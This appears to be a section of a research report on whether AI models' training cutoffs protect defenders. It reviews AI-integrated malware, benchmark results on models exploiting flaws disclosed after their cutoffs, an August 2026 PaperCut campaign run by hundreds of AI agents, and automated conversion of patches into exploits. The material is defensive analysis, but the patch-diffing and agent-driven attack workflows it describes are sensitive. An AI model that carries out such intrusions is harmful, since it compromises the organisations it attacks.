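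Later examples have been more ambitious than successful. In February, the next *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described HONESTCUE, which gets part of its code from Gemini and never saves that part as a file, so there is nothing on the disk for a signature to match. Google thinks one person or a small group was testing the idea. *The Closed Quorum* (Fetterman, 2026), written for Cisco Talos, described CLOSEDQUORUM, which chooses its next step by a vote among up to four commercial models. Most malware takes orders from a server that its operator controls, and defenders find and block that server (Markovic, 2026, *Researchers uncover malware that uses AI to choose its next move*). CLOSEDQUORUM has no such server. Fetterman had no confirmation that anyone had used it, and the public version had placeholders instead of access keys. On 29 October, though, Cisco Talos reported that it had seen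 another AI-integrated system for controlling malware, NIK C2, in the wild.

For malware that queries a language model while it runs, the model's cutoff has little effect on the attack. PROMPTSTEAL named one specific model, so the model's knowledge stayed fixed, but listing a computer's hardware and copying documents don't require recent knowledge. PROMPTFLUX requested the latest version of a Gemini model, which Google reads as protection against the retirement of older versions. This would also have given the program newer knowledge whenever Google updated the model behind that name, without any work by the malware's author.

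Malware that calls a model also gives defenders something new to look for. SentinelOne's *LABScon25 Replay* explains that signatures fail against code that does not exist until the program runs, but the program usually has to carry its instructions to the model and a key for the model provider's service. SentinelOne searched a year of files on VirusTotal, a site where people submit suspicious files, and found more than 7,000 containing such keys. Most were harmless programs whose developers had left a key in by mistake, according to Security Affairs' *Researchers expose MalTerminal, an LLM-enabled malware pioneer*, so a key alone is weak evidence that a file is malicious. CAIRN, the search toolkit that Fetterman (2026) presents in *Introducing CAIRN*, grades its pattern rules to account for this. The lowest grade records only that a file contains traces of AI use, the next requires combinations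 of traces that suggest the program actually uses AI when it runs, and the highest identifies a known family.

The key is also a weak point, since the malware loses its model when the provider cancels the key. Providers sometimes break the malware unintentionally. MalTerminal, perhaps the earliest program of this type, depended on a GPT-4 service that closed in late 2023, as TechRadar's *Hackers are using GPT-4 to build a virtual assistant* notes, so it went out of date far more drastically than a model does after its cutoff. Attackers have begun to prepare for losing access. The May 2026 edition of the *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* describes PROMPTSPY, Android malware whose operators can replace its keys remotely.

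Existing defences seem to have worked well so far. While looking for malware that uses language models, Akamai found a file that VirusTotal already listed as malicious and that matched several existing YARA rules. Unit 42 collected 405 samples with some connection to AI and searched its customers' records for them. Only 12 had reached a protected computer, and the company's products detected all 12 with methods that predate this kind of malware. Most of the rest were demonstrations, security tests or ordinary malware with an AI brand name attached.

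That result is weaker evidence about malware that rewrites itself than it looks. Palo Alto Networks was evaluating its own products, and the records from customers' computers end in June 2025, more than a year before publication and before most of the programs described above became known. Unit 42 doesn't describe any of the 12 as calling a model while running. Unit 42 also searched for the 405 files by their hashes, which match only exact copies. The search would have missed a program that rewrote itself on each machine, because its hash would have been different every time.

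Two days after Unit 42 published these figures, *Unit 42 warns AI has shifted balance of power* (Kapko, 2026) reported the same team's much gloomier view that AI had tipped the balance towards attackers and that organisations were not ready for what was coming. The two are compatible because the malware study counted files, while the warning was about attackers who use AI agents. An agent that works through a stolen account and ordinary administrative tools may leave no hostile file. Hashes and file patterns are of little use against that kind of attacker, so defenders have to rely on behaviour rules.

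## Do models attack worse on what came after their cutoff?

A model can supply an attacker with facts or skill. "Version 4.2 of this mail server lets strangers read the address book" is a fact that becomes less useful as owners update. Skill is the ability to read a program that nobody has described and find its flaws. Programming languages and the mistakes people make in them change slowly, so a model that can do this today will still be able to do it in two years. Premise 3, that success depends on knowing what has changed since the cutoff, is true for an attacker who relies on facts but mostly false for one who relies on skill.

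### Separating memory from skill

The offline test of premise 3, on flaws from before and after the cutoff, can also give a figure for how much a model relies on memory. Let s be the chance that the model solves a flaw by working it out, and m the chance that it remembers enough to solve a flaw it could not have worked out. Memory is no help after the cutoff, so the success rates are

Before = s + (1 − s)m

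After = s

which gives m = (Before − After) / (1 − After). A model that solves 60% of the older flaws and 40% of the newer ones has m = 0.2/0.6, so memory gives it a third of the flaws that its skill would have missed.

The formula assumes that the newer flaws are no harder than the older ones. They may well be harder, since people and automatic tools tend to find the easy ones first. Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) checked for this in *Patch-to-PoC*, in a test on 100 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. Flaws that depend on precise timing were by far the hardest for their models, and made up 24% of both the older and newer groups. The main types of programming error were also about equally common in the two groups. This rules out the most obvious differences in difficulty, though not all of them.

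Cutoffs are also imprecise. *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026) used flaws in website plugins that became public between 15 September and 27 October 2025, but the researchers could only assume that their models' training data ended in the first half of that year. They argued that nothing had leaked because no model found the flaw that was disclosed earliest. This is weak evidence, because a model can fail to use something it has read. Imprecise cutoffs usually make memory look less important than it is. Suppose a model solves 60% of the flaws it has learned about and 40% of the others. If a quarter of the flaws published before the cutoff had too little coverage for the model to learn them, the measured gap is 15 points instead of 20.

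A newly disclosed flaw is often in old code. In *CyberGym*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) dated nine previously unknown flaws that their agents found by accident, which had been in the software for at least 969 days on average. A model may therefore have been trained on the faulty code long before anyone reported the flaw. For this reason, these comparisons show whether a model needs to know about the flaw, but give little evidence about whether it needs to know the software.

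### CyberGym-E2E

*CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) is the most demanding of these tests. It has 920 real flaws from 139 open-source projects, all found by Google's automatic testing service. The model gets an old version of a project, typically with more than half a million lines of code, and the tools to build it. It has to find a flaw without being told where to look, write an input that makes the program crash, and write a patch. The attempt succeeds if the crash goes away and the project's own tests still pass. Each attempt was limited to 90 minutes and $10, and any use of the network to look up answers counted as cheating under the instructions.

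On the first 615 flaws, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 19.2% of the time, GPT-5.2-Codex 20.7% and Gemini 3 Pro 22.6%. More than half of the Opus runs had hit the cost limit, and without it the success rate rose to 34.1%. Shi and colleagues added newer flaws and divided the results by disclosure date, leaving out Gemini 3 Pro because Google had retired it by then. Opus 4.5, with a May 2025 cutoff and no cost limit, solved 34.2% of the flaws disclosed before its cutoff and 34.8% of those disclosed after. GPT-5.2, with an August 2025 cutoff, solved 21.7% of the earlier flaws and 13.0% of the later ones. The p-value for the GPT-5.2 gap was 0.19, meaning that if the date made no difference, a gap at least this large would still appear by chance about one time in five. Shi and colleagues call the results before and after the cutoff statistically indistinguishable.

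That does not show that they are equal. The paper does not give the number of flaws in each group, but the percentages and p-values nearly determine it. Assuming about 600 older flaws, the only fraction that rounds to GPT-5.2's 13.0% on newer flaws and fits the published p-values is 6 out of 46. By the same reasoning, Opus solved 24 of 69 newer flaws. The 95% confidence interval for the GPT-5.2 gap runs from about −4 to +16 percentage points, so the data are consistent with anything from slightly better performance on newer flaws to a loss of most of the model's ability.

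The lack of a significant difference mostly reflects the small sample of 46 newer flaws. If GPT-5.2 really did lose 8.7 points after its cutoff, a test this size would find a significant difference only about a quarter of the time. Raising that to 80% would take roughly 200 newer flaws. Even the Opus result, where the rates before and after the cutoff almost match, is compatible with a loss of up to 10 points.

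If the 8.7 points are real, the formula gives m = 0.087/0.87, or 10%. Harder flaws don't explain the gap very well, because Opus did as well as before on a set of newer flaws that probably included most of the same ones. Lost memory of the listed flaws doesn't fully explain it either. The model could succeed by finding any flaw in the project, and it usually found one that wasn't listed. On the first 615 tasks, GPT-5.2-Codex's patches fixed the listed flaw only 6.5% of the time, so forgetting every listed flaw would lower its score by about 6.5 points. The older projects might contain other flaws that the model remembered, or the gap might be partly luck.

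This also weakens the test. When an attempt succeeds through a flaw other than the listed one, the listed flaw's disclosure date has little bearing on the result, and such attempts could hide a real effect of memory. Splitting the results by whether the model found the listed flaw would give a clearer answer, but with 46 newer flaws there would be few successes to count.

### Other comparisons

Wang and colleagues' CyberGym, which CyberGym-E2E grew out of, has larger groups but older models. Its standard task includes a short description of the flaw. In Pu and colleagues' test, the model had no internet access. It was given the released fix for each kernel flaw and had to show that the unfixed version was vulnerable. The intervals in the table are for the fall in success after the cutoff, in percentage points, and a negative number means the model did better on newer flaws.

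| Source | Model | Solved, before cutoff | Solved, after cutoff | 95% interval for the fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5, no cost limit | 34.2% | 34.8% (24 of 69) | −13 to 10 |
| Shi and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5, $10 limit | 19.4% | 18.8% (13 of 69) | −11 to 9 |
| Shi and colleagues | GPT-5.2, $10 limit | 21.7% | 13.0% (6 of 46) | −4 to 16 |
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-4.1 | 9.7% | 5.6% (8 of 142) | −1 to 7 |
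| Wang and colleagues | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.9% | 12.5% (11 of 88) | −9 to 5 |
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 7.7% | 8.0% (9 of 113) | −7 to 4 |
| Wang and colleagues | o4-mini | 2.4% | 2.8% (4 of 142) | −5 to 2 |
| Pu and colleagues | GPT-5.1 Codex Max | 58.6% | 52.4% (22 of 42) | −13 to 25 |
| Pu and colleagues | GPT-5.1 Codex | 48.3% | 45.2% (19 of 42) | −16 to 22 |

Five of the nine success rates fell and four rose slightly. Models in the same study faced many of the same flaws, so the nine results are not independent. None of the drops is statistically significant, though the success rates of GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.2 each fell by about 40%, which would matter if it were real. GPT-4.1's drop looks less convincing because, in the same study, it reproduced 3.5% of all the flaws and 3.5% of the newer ones (5 of 142) when given no description.

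An earlier and much smaller comparison points the same way. *SEC-bench* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku, both trained on data up to the late summer of 2023, on 15 flaws from before that cutoff and 15 from after it. GPT-4o demonstrated one of the older flaws and none of the newer ones, and Haiku demonstrated none. GPT-4o repaired five older flaws and six newer ones, while Haiku repaired three older and two newer. Each of these differences is a single flaw, so the reported p-value of 0.27 is almost no evidence about whether a gap exists.

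There is some evidence that memory matters more for repairs than for attacks. Endor Labs, a software security company, audited coding agents on a benchmark of security fixes and found that recall from training was the main form of cheating it could confirm. A published fix is short text that a model can reproduce. Working attacks are less often public and usually have to suit one version of a program, so there is less for a model to memorise.

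Together, the comparisons contradict the strong form of premise 3. Models that depended on remembered flaws would have failed almost completely after their cutoffs, but most of these models succeeded about as often after their cutoffs as before. Some models may still do moderately worse, perhaps by 5 or 10 points.

Even a loss of that size is small next to other differences. Removing the cost limit raised Opus 4.5's score on CyberGym-E2E by 15 points. GPT-5.4 reached 65.9% on the full set of 920 flaws, about three times the rate of GPT-5.2-Codex on the first 615. On the original CyberGym, the best single model scored 17.9% at launch, Claude Mythos Preview scored 83.1% in April 2026, and several companies have since reported more than 90%, according to depthfirst's *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1*. Memory also adds less as skill rises. With m at 10%, it adds 8.7 points for a model that solves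 13% of flaws by skill, and only one point for a model that solves 90% that way.

### The GPT-4 study of 2024

*LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024) first drew wide attention to models attacking flaws newer than their training. In the experiment, GPT-4 tried to exploit 15 published flaws, mostly in web software. With the public description of each flaw, it exploited 87% of them within five tries. Without the descriptions, it exploited 7%, or one flaw. Eleven of the flaws had become public after the model's cutoff in November 2023. Given the descriptions, GPT-4 exploited nine of those, even though its training data did not cover them.

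The security researcher Chris Rohlf objected that the model could search the web. In *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (2024), he found public attack code for 11 of the flaws, often linked from the official entry. When he gave GPT-4 only the description of one of these flaws, it failed because the description lacked a detail that the public code contained. He concluded that the agent had probably been finding and assembling other people's work. Fang and colleagues had not released their logs or instructions, so outsiders could not check this.

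The objection is strong against the claim that GPT-4 had the skill to build the attacks itself, but it does much less to support premise 3. If Rohlf is right, a model with an outdated memory succeeded because it could read what others had published after its cutoff, which is a problem for premise 4. The 87% figure is therefore not evidence that the model's skill was independent of its cutoff date, or that the cutoff protected anyone.

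GPT-4's success rate fell from 87% to 7% when it wasn't given a description of the flaw, which shows how poor it was at finding flaws for itself. Without a description, it identified the right flaw a third of the time but exploited only one of those it found. In 2024, an attacker using this model therefore needed someone else to discover the flaw first, and needed a source of recent information about it.

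### Teams of agents facing flaws they had not read about

Some of the same researchers then tried to make GPT-4 less dependent on descriptions of the flaws. In *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*, Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues (2026) divided the work between a planner, a manager and several specialists, all running on GPT-4. They tested the team without descriptions on 14 web flaws disclosed after the model's cutoff, and checked that the agents had not looked the flaws up. The team exploited 42% of them within five tries, twice the rate of a single agent without descriptions. The flaws were "zero-days" only in the sense that they were new to the model. They were already public, and the software's makers could already have fixed them.

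The team's success rate on a single try was 18%. If tries were independent, five of them would have solved 1 − 0.82⁵, or 63%, of the flaws at least once. The actual figure was much lower, so the team must have been solving the same few flaws repeatedly and failing on the others, where more tries did little to make up for a skill the model lacked.

Each specialist also had five or six documents about its own type of flaw, and the success rate per try fell by about half when the researchers removed them. General material like this goes out of date slowly, because the common types of web flaw have been known for many years. Better organisation and a few documents made up for part of what the model lacked, without any information about the particular targets. Fourteen flaws are too few for precise figures, but the team exploited several even though none of them were in GPT-4's training data.

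### Flaws that nobody has found yet

A model that can find zero-day vulnerabilities depends even less on its cutoff, because it examines the current, fully patched program for remaining flaws. This requires general knowledge of how programs go wrong, but no memory of specific past flaws.

In 2025 models had a limited ability to find previously unknown flaws. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 search 431 open-source projects, and confirmed 7 such flaws found by GPT-4.1 and 22 found by GPT-5. By 2026 finding them had become routine. Independent firms assessed 1,752 findings from Claude Mythos Preview and confirmed 90.6%, according to Lbath and colleagues, and some of these were in code that experts had been checking for years. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating found unknown flaws in other organisations' systems and used them in attacks that lasted days to weeks. Hugging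 Face, one of the victims, independently confirmed the attacks.

Restricting the best models delays other attackers by months at most. In October 2026, 94.5% of the flaws that DeepSeek V4 Pro reported in one company's working code proved to be real. Anyone can download that model and keep using it on new software, however old its knowledge gets. Nobody knows how many flaws the model missed, so the 94.5% does not measure the chance of finding a way into a particular target.

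Defenders can run the same search on their own software and fix the flaws they find before an attacker finds them. That helps, but different models find different flaws. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 found 25 in total, and only 4 were found by both. A company that fixes everything one model reports may still have flaws that another model could find.

Finding a flaw is also only part of an attack. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, May 2026) gave models 898 known flaws, each with an input that triggered it, and asked for a working attack within two hours. Mythos Preview succeeded with 157 and GPT-5.5 with 120. They also broke in through flaws other than the assigned one in another 69 and 90 cases, respectively. The models may have remembered some of these other flaws, but the researchers also saw agents discover them during the test. GPT-5.4 took 71 minutes and about $16 to build a working attack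 on a flaw that became public only after the model's cutoff.

### What the tests leave out

The ExploitGym totals come from programs with their standard built-in protections switched off. When the researchers switched the protections on and reran the successful cases, Mythos Preview's successes fell from 157 to 45 and GPT-5.5's from 120 to 21. GPT-5.4 failed on the newer flaw. Most of the protections are older than any current model and appear in many textbooks, so the models had plenty of information about them. The protections also hindered attackers before AI, so a defence does not have to be new or secret to be effective.

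Shi and colleagues, Wang and colleagues and Pu and colleagues all supplied the source code, which makes their tests easier than many real attacks. An attacker can read the code of an open-source image viewer but usually can't read the code of a bank's payment system, or even find out which version the bank runs. Without the code, a model has to rely more on what it remembers from training, and outdated knowledge could mislead it more. The tests also cover only new flaws, not other changes since the cutoff. A model that does equally well on old and new flaws might still assume that a company's staff log in the way they did last year.

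Nobody was watching for the attacks, either, so the models could fail many times and lose only a little time and money. In Pu and colleagues' study, GPT-5.1 Codex Max needed about five attempts on average for the flaws it solved, and solved only one in ten of those on the first attempt. Suppose a company's alarms have a 20% chance of detecting each failed attempt. After four failures, the chance that the attacker is still undetected is 0.8⁴, or 41%. An attacker with a copy of the software can avoid this risk by practising in private and attacking the real target only once. A bank's network is much harder to copy, because it includes the bank's own settings, its alert rules and the people who read the alerts.

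The tests therefore measure whether a model can find and use a flaw when mistakes have no consequences. A model with outdated expectations might make more mistakes on a live network, and each mistake could give defenders time to cut it off. Measuring this effect would require an experiment with active defenders.

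## What web access gives back to the attacker

A cutoff keeps new fixes out of a model's weights, but anyone with web access can put a published fix into the model's context within minutes of its release. Premise 4 is that the attacker cannot learn about changes in time. For published changes, this depends on whether the attacker can find the notice, work out what changed and build an attack before the target installs the fix. In August 2026, somebody with an AI model did so in an afternoon.

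### How a fix becomes an attack

Suppose the maker of a ticket-booking program releases version 8 and warns that version 7 has a security flaw in its checkout. An agent finds the notice, downloads both versions and compares them. Almost the only difference is that version 8 rejects discounts above 100%, so version 7 must accept a discount of 200% and pay customers to take tickets. The agent installs version 7 on its own machine, confirms that the trick works there and fails on version 8, and then tries it on a real ticket office.

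An attacker can learn what was wrong with a program by comparing the patched version with the old one. The attacker then needs to search only the parts that changed instead of the whole program. Even if the maker describes the patch vaguely, the new version has to contain the change.

People compared versions this way long before language models, but the work was slow and few people could do it. The WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after the patch for the flaw it used (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*). In a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant, attackers took a month or more to exploit 16 of 25 patched flaws.

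When programmers develop software in public, the fix for a flaw is often visible before anyone announces the flaw. *Pocevolve* (Tran, Widyasari et al., 2026) examined 26,803 flaws whose public records link to a fix on GitHub. For 97.1% of them, the fix was public before the flaw's CVE record, by a median of 18 days. An attacker who watches the code can therefore start work before a defender who waits for the CVE record knows there is a fix to install.

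### The PaperCut campaign

PaperCut's print-management software runs on an organisation's own server, often with extensive rights over the rest of the network. On 27 August 2026 the company published an advisory and emergency patches for two flaws that together let an outsider take over the server. GreyNoise reconstructed what one attacker, probably a Russian speaker, did next.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
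|---|---|
| 27 August | PaperCut publishes its advisory |
| 31 August, 14:44 | The attacker creates an empty workspace, downloads the advisory and the old and new versions, and searches the web for existing exploits |
| 15:54 | The attacker compares the versions, then builds exploits and tests them on patched and unpatched servers in Africa |
| 16:35 | The attacker sets up a private copy of a vulnerable network |
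| 18:39 | First break-in at a real target, in Australia |
| 21:00 | Full control of that target's network |
| 1 September, 08:30 | Hundreds of agents launch the main campaign |
| 2 September, 15:45 | Last recorded break-in |

The first break-in came 3 hours and 55 minutes after the attacker created the workspace. The attacker built the list of targets while developing the exploit. The list had 1,005 addresses by 16:26, more than two hours before the attacker could successfully attack any of them. The main campaign reached 11 organisations in its first 26 seconds and 78 in its first hour. By the end, the attacker had broken into at least 440 servers at 395 identified organisations in 48 countries. Nearly half the servers were in education, probably because schools and universities are PaperCut's main customers.

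The agents ran on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, inside OpenAI's Codex harness. The advisory was only four days old, so whichever DeepSeek model they used had finished training before it was published. All the model's information about these two flaws had to come through its context, and that information was sufficient.

A person directed the campaign, though GreyNoise told SC Media (*PaperCut MF/NG flaws attacked with hundreds of AI agents*) that the agents did the overwhelming majority of the tasks on their own, with a handful of apparent human interruptions. At 16:04 on the first day, the system stopped to ask for permission to continue. The attacker also supplied a list of 28 countries to avoid, but the agents did not follow it reliably. By GreyNoise's country figures, 20 of the 440 servers were in countries on the list, including nine in South Africa and five in Brazil.

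The attacker gained full control of the network at only 12 organisations, taking between 5 and 144 minutes each time. At many of the other victims, the attacker had not tried yet, so the low number does not show that their defences held. The campaign's way in was days old, but one of the three routes from there to full control used Windows flaws from 2021 that some victims had never patched. Any current model could have learned about those flaws in training.

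At least one apparently vulnerable server survived because a Cloudflare web application firewall, which inspects traffic before it reaches the program, blocked the attack. The firewall could have used a new rule for these flaws or an old, general one, and the attacker would have seen the same failure either way. The case shows that a server can be protected before its owner installs the patch.

### Did the attacker have somebody else's exploit?

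The attacker's web search could have turned up a working exploit. Chris Rohlf raised the same objection to the GPT-4 study of 2024. Other attackers were already using working exploits for the PaperCut flaws when the company released its patches, according to SC Media, but it is unclear whether anyone had published one by 31 August. GreyNoise's timeline lists the search but not its results.

The order of events suggests that the search found nothing ready to use. The attacker compared the two versions afterwards, which would be odd if it already had a finished exploit, and needed almost three more hours to break into a real target. This isn't proof, because published exploits often need repairs and an agent may compare versions just to be thorough.

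If public code existed, the campaign shows that an agent can find, adapt and deploy other people's work within hours; if not, it shows that an agent can build the exploit from the patch. The second would take more skill, but premise 4 fails either way, because the attacker acquired post-cutoff knowledge while hundreds of targets were still vulnerable. We would need experiments in which nobody else's exploit is available to determine how much the model can do with a patch alone.

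### Experiments with patches

In *CyberBinGym* (2026), Wijayadi, Xiao and colleagues tested agents on 100 flaws from 53 widely used open-source projects. They gave each agent the versions from before and after the fix, compiled as a customer would receive a commercial program. Compiled code lacks the names and comments that help people read it. The median program had 2,794 functions, and the agents got no source code, no description of the flaw and no web search. Each agent first had to produce an input that crashed the old version but not the new one, which shows that it had located the flaw. It also had to break into a running copy of the old version and read a secret file.

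The strongest agent, running GPT-5.6, triggered 88 of the flaws and broke in 20 times. Claude Opus 5 triggered 85 and broke in 6 times, while China's Kimi K3 triggered 64 and never broke in. GPT-5.6 averaged just over two hours and $28 per task. The models had their safeguards switched off, so an ordinary customer would probably have less success with them.

Wijayadi and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 on 20 of the tasks with and without the new version to find out how much the patch contributed. This resembles the comparison premise 4 needs. With the new version, the agent triggered 18 flaws instead of 11 and broke in five times instead of twice, at a slightly lower cost. The rise from 11 to 18 is unlikely to be luck, but the rise from two to five could easily be. A review of all 26 successful break-ins in the main experiment gives further evidence that the patch helped. In 17 of them, the agent's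 record shows that the patch led it to the flaw it used.

In some other cases the patch helped the agent rule out a flaw. The agent worked out what the patch had fixed, judged that flaw too weak to be useful, and looked for a better one in the same unpatched version. So a patch for a minor flaw can still draw an attacker's attention to a program with more serious ones.

A written description of the flaw added little once the agent had the patch. On 50 tasks, GPT-5.6 broke in 12 times without a description and 10 times with one. A software maker that publishes a fix therefore gains little protection against an agent like this by keeping the advisory vague.

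Pu and colleagues set an easier task in their Linux kernel test, because the agents had the source code and only had to crash the unfixed kernel. GPT-5.1 Codex Max succeeded with 56 of the 100 flaws, averaging 19 minutes and $4 per case. GPT-5.1 Codex succeeded with 47. Rerunning GPT-5.1 Codex Max on all the flaws, and repeatedly on those it still failed, raised its total to 64, where it levelled off.

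Xiao and colleagues at Anthropic went further and asked models to write complete exploits without internet access. They tested 18 flaws in the part of the Firefox browser that runs programs on web pages, and 21 in the Windows kernel. All the Windows flaws were newer than the models' knowledge cutoffs. Each model got three tries at each flaw, and a flaw is counted in the table if any try succeeded.

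| Source | Software | Model | Triggered the flaw | Complete exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wijayadi and colleagues | 100 flaws, compiled programs | GPT-5.6 | 88% | 20% |
| Wijayadi and colleagues | The same | Claude Opus 5 | 85% | 6% |
| Wijayadi and colleagues | The same | Kimi K3 | 64% | 0% |
| Pu and colleagues | 100 flaws, Linux kernel | GPT-5.1 Codex Max | 56% | not tested |
| Pu and colleagues | The same | GPT-5.1 Codex | 47% | not tested |
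| Xiao and colleagues | 18 flaws, Firefox | Claude Mythos Preview | 78% | 44% |
| Xiao and colleagues | The same | Claude Opus 4.8 | 61% | 11% |
| Xiao and colleagues | 21 flaws, Windows kernel | Claude Mythos Preview | 86% | 38% |
| Xiao and colleagues | The same | Claude Opus 4.8 | 71% | 0% |

The rows can't be used to rank the models, because the tasks, the number of tries and the material supplied all differ. But they all show a large gap between triggering a flaw and turning it into an attack. A good model with the patch in its context can now usually find out what was wrong. Exploiting the flaw is still uncertain even for the best of these models, and standard protections make it harder. Wijayadi and colleagues took the 20 programs that GPT-5.6 had broken into and rebuilt them with such protections switched on. The agent then got into only two of them, though some of that drop came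 from technical failures and ordinary variation between runs.

Simpler software is easier to exploit. Tran and colleagues gave models only the fixes for 190 flaws in JavaScript packages, the building blocks of many websites. With the more successful of their two set-ups, Qwen3.7-Plus demonstrated 85.3% of the flaws, for an average of less than 25 cents each. Many of these flaws are old enough for the model to have read about them, so memory may explain some of its success. Success rates from early or mid-2026 will also soon be out of date. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that this newer model reproduced 1,724 Linux kernel flaws and built 948 working exploits. We cannot compare those results with the ones in the table without knowing how much information the model had about each flaw.

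### Attacks before users can get the fix

Although Firefox updates itself, attackers can see fixes before users receive them because Mozilla develops the browser in public. For the flaws that Xiao and colleagues studied, the fix was visible for a median of 19 days before the release that contained it. Mythos Preview built its first Firefox exploit in just under an hour. An attacker who had started using that model when the fix appeared would have had almost three weeks before any user could install the fix.

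That experiment used only one component of Firefox, and a real attack would also have to get past the barrier the browser puts between web pages and the rest of the computer. The research organisation Epoch AI tested a complete attack in October 2026. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes how GLM 5.3, a model with downloadable weights from the Chinese company Z.ai, built web pages that could read files on a visitor's computer. The visitor only had to load the page. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing.

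In KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026), a Z.ai model received a particular Firefox version, some simple tools and everything public up to that version's release day. Its only instruction was to look for fixes that had not reached the stable release. Mozilla labels such fixes as ordinary improvements, but the model identified them and chose which to use without further help. It succeeded against all six versions that were current between 17 September and 26 October. Z.ai had released the model in August, so the model very probably knew of these fixes only from its context.

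The Russian news report *GLM 5.3 превращает исправления в уязвимости* (2026) explains that, besides the public fixes, each attack relied on an unpublished flaw to escape the browser's isolation, which the model found anew each time. Building an attack took 12 to 48 hours. Mozilla fixed the unpublished flaw in Firefox 159 on 27 October, after Epoch AI had reported it. The same approach failed against Google's Chrome after about $100,000 of attempts, so success against one well-maintained browser does not guarantee success against another.

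Until the release comes out, a company that installs every update within an hour is as exposed to this kind of attack as one that never updates. Only the software maker can shorten that wait, and Mozilla has started to do so by moving its small releases from monthly to roughly weekly.

### From a rumour, and without being asked

An attacker may be able to find an exploit without seeing the fix. In August 2026 Anil Madhavapeddy, who helps maintain the compiler for the OCaml programming language, wrote that his AI agents had found an exploit when he knew only roughly what the flaw was. He could have used it well before the public patch. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes the post along with a comment by the programmer Simon Willison, who thinks discovery this fast is incompatible with open-source projects' practice of keeping new flaws confidential while they prepare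 a fix.

This is one expert's account of one flaw in software he knows very well, and a stranger might have needed a better hint. The account is still plausible, because agents can already find unknown flaws by searching whole programs, and a hint like "there is something wrong in the part that reads dates" rules out most of the program. The hint is also much harder to keep secret than the details, because maintainers have to discuss the problem with each other and with the people who distribute their software.

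The slow part for the PaperCut attacker was noticing the advisory or deciding to act on it, which took four days. Software can do that too. On 16 November 2026, Google's threat researchers reported a framework called exploit_agent, which they had found on an attacker's exposed server. *Google Says AI Agents Now Turn Patches Into Working Exploits* (Faisal, 2026) describes how the framework monitored popular web applications for security updates, compared the code before and after each one, drafted an exploit and launched it, without human involvement at any step. Google says the framework exploited flaws in real attacks, according to *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* (Arghire, 2026).

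A single framework does not show how common such tools are. Lbath and colleagues, whose evidence ends nine days before Google's report, found no source that attributed a measurable share of intrusions to AI agents. But the framework does everything the ticket-office example requires without its operator having to read the news.

### The race as an inequality

Start the clock when the fix becomes public. Let R be the time until the attacker has the fix in the model's context, B the time to build a working exploit from it, and P the time until the target has installed it. The attacker gains from retrieval only if

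R + B < P

This condition is necessary but not sufficient for a break-in, since the attacker also has to find the target and get past its other defences. In the PaperCut campaign, R was about four days and B was under four hours. Well over nine-tenths of the attacker's time had passed before the model did anything, so a much faster model would have shortened the total very little.

Across many targets, the attacker can still reach the share for which P is greater than R + B. Qualys's 2025 patching data allow a rough estimate of that share for a typical flaw in CISA's catalogue. The table is based on the assumptions that patching proceeds at a steady rate between Qualys's published points and that the fix came out on the day CISA listed the flaw.

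| Attacker | R | B | Targets still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model without web access, replaced by a newer one that learned of the flaw in training | 4 months | 4 hours | about 18% |
| Person who reads the advisory and builds the exploit by hand | 4 days | 2 weeks | about 48% |
| Model with web access, at the PaperCut attacker's pace | 4 days | 4 hours | about 75% |
| Automatic watcher with the same model | minutes | 4 hours | about 87% |

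The first row uses a four-month gap between cutoff and release, the shortest among the models in the first section's table, so it favors the attacker without web access. Even in that row, web access raises the reachable share from about 18% to about 75%, restoring most of what the attacker lost to the cutoff.

The difference between the second and third rows is smaller than accounts of AI speed might suggest. An expert who needed two weeks would still have found nearly half of the targets open. The model's larger contribution may be that the attacker no longer has to be an expert or hire one. Xiao and colleagues estimate that a complete Windows exploit costs about $2,000, using a model that is not generally available.

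For an individual organisation, the exact value of P matters more than these averages. For this flaw, an organisation that installs urgent patches within two days is safe from the first three attackers in the table but not from the fourth. Microsoft's automatic patching service for companies takes about a week to offer a patch to 90% of enrolled machines, and doesn't force a restart until day 11. Xiao and colleagues calculate that Mythos Preview would have finished all eight Windows exploits before the first of those machines received the update. Patching within days used to be fast enough against almost everyone who built exploits from the patch, but now it is fast enough only if something else, such as the firewall in the PaperCut case, protects the machine in the meantime.

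### Has the time to exploit really fallen?

If attackers have widely adopted these methods, attacks should now follow patches sooner than before, but published statistics conflict on this. Google's Mandiant measures the average time from a patch to the first attack it knows of. That average fell from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to 5 days in 2023, and to an estimated −7 days in 2025, meaning that the first attack came a week before the patch on average. VulnCheck finds no such trend in the share of flaws that attackers exploit on or before the day of disclosure.

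Lbath and colleagues compared the two with public records, and their results were closer to VulnCheck's. For flaws that CISA listed as exploited within 90 days of their CVE record, the median delay was 2 to 5 days each year from 2022 to 2026. CISA listed between 24% and 30% of each year's entries on or before the day of the record, again with no trend. Public exploit code has not appeared earlier either. It took a median of 5 days in 2026, compared with 1 to 2 days from 2020 to 2025.

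Much of the disagreement could come from comparing averages with medians. If attackers exploit seven of ten flaws 5 days after the patch and the other three 35 days before it, the average is −7 days, as in Mandiant's estimate. The median is 5 days, and 30% of the flaws are exploited before the patch, both in line with the CISA records. A few flaws that attackers used secretly for months can pull the average below zero even if attackers take as long as ever to build an exploit from a patch. The sources also measure from different events and cover different attacks, so there is no reason to expect their numbers to match.

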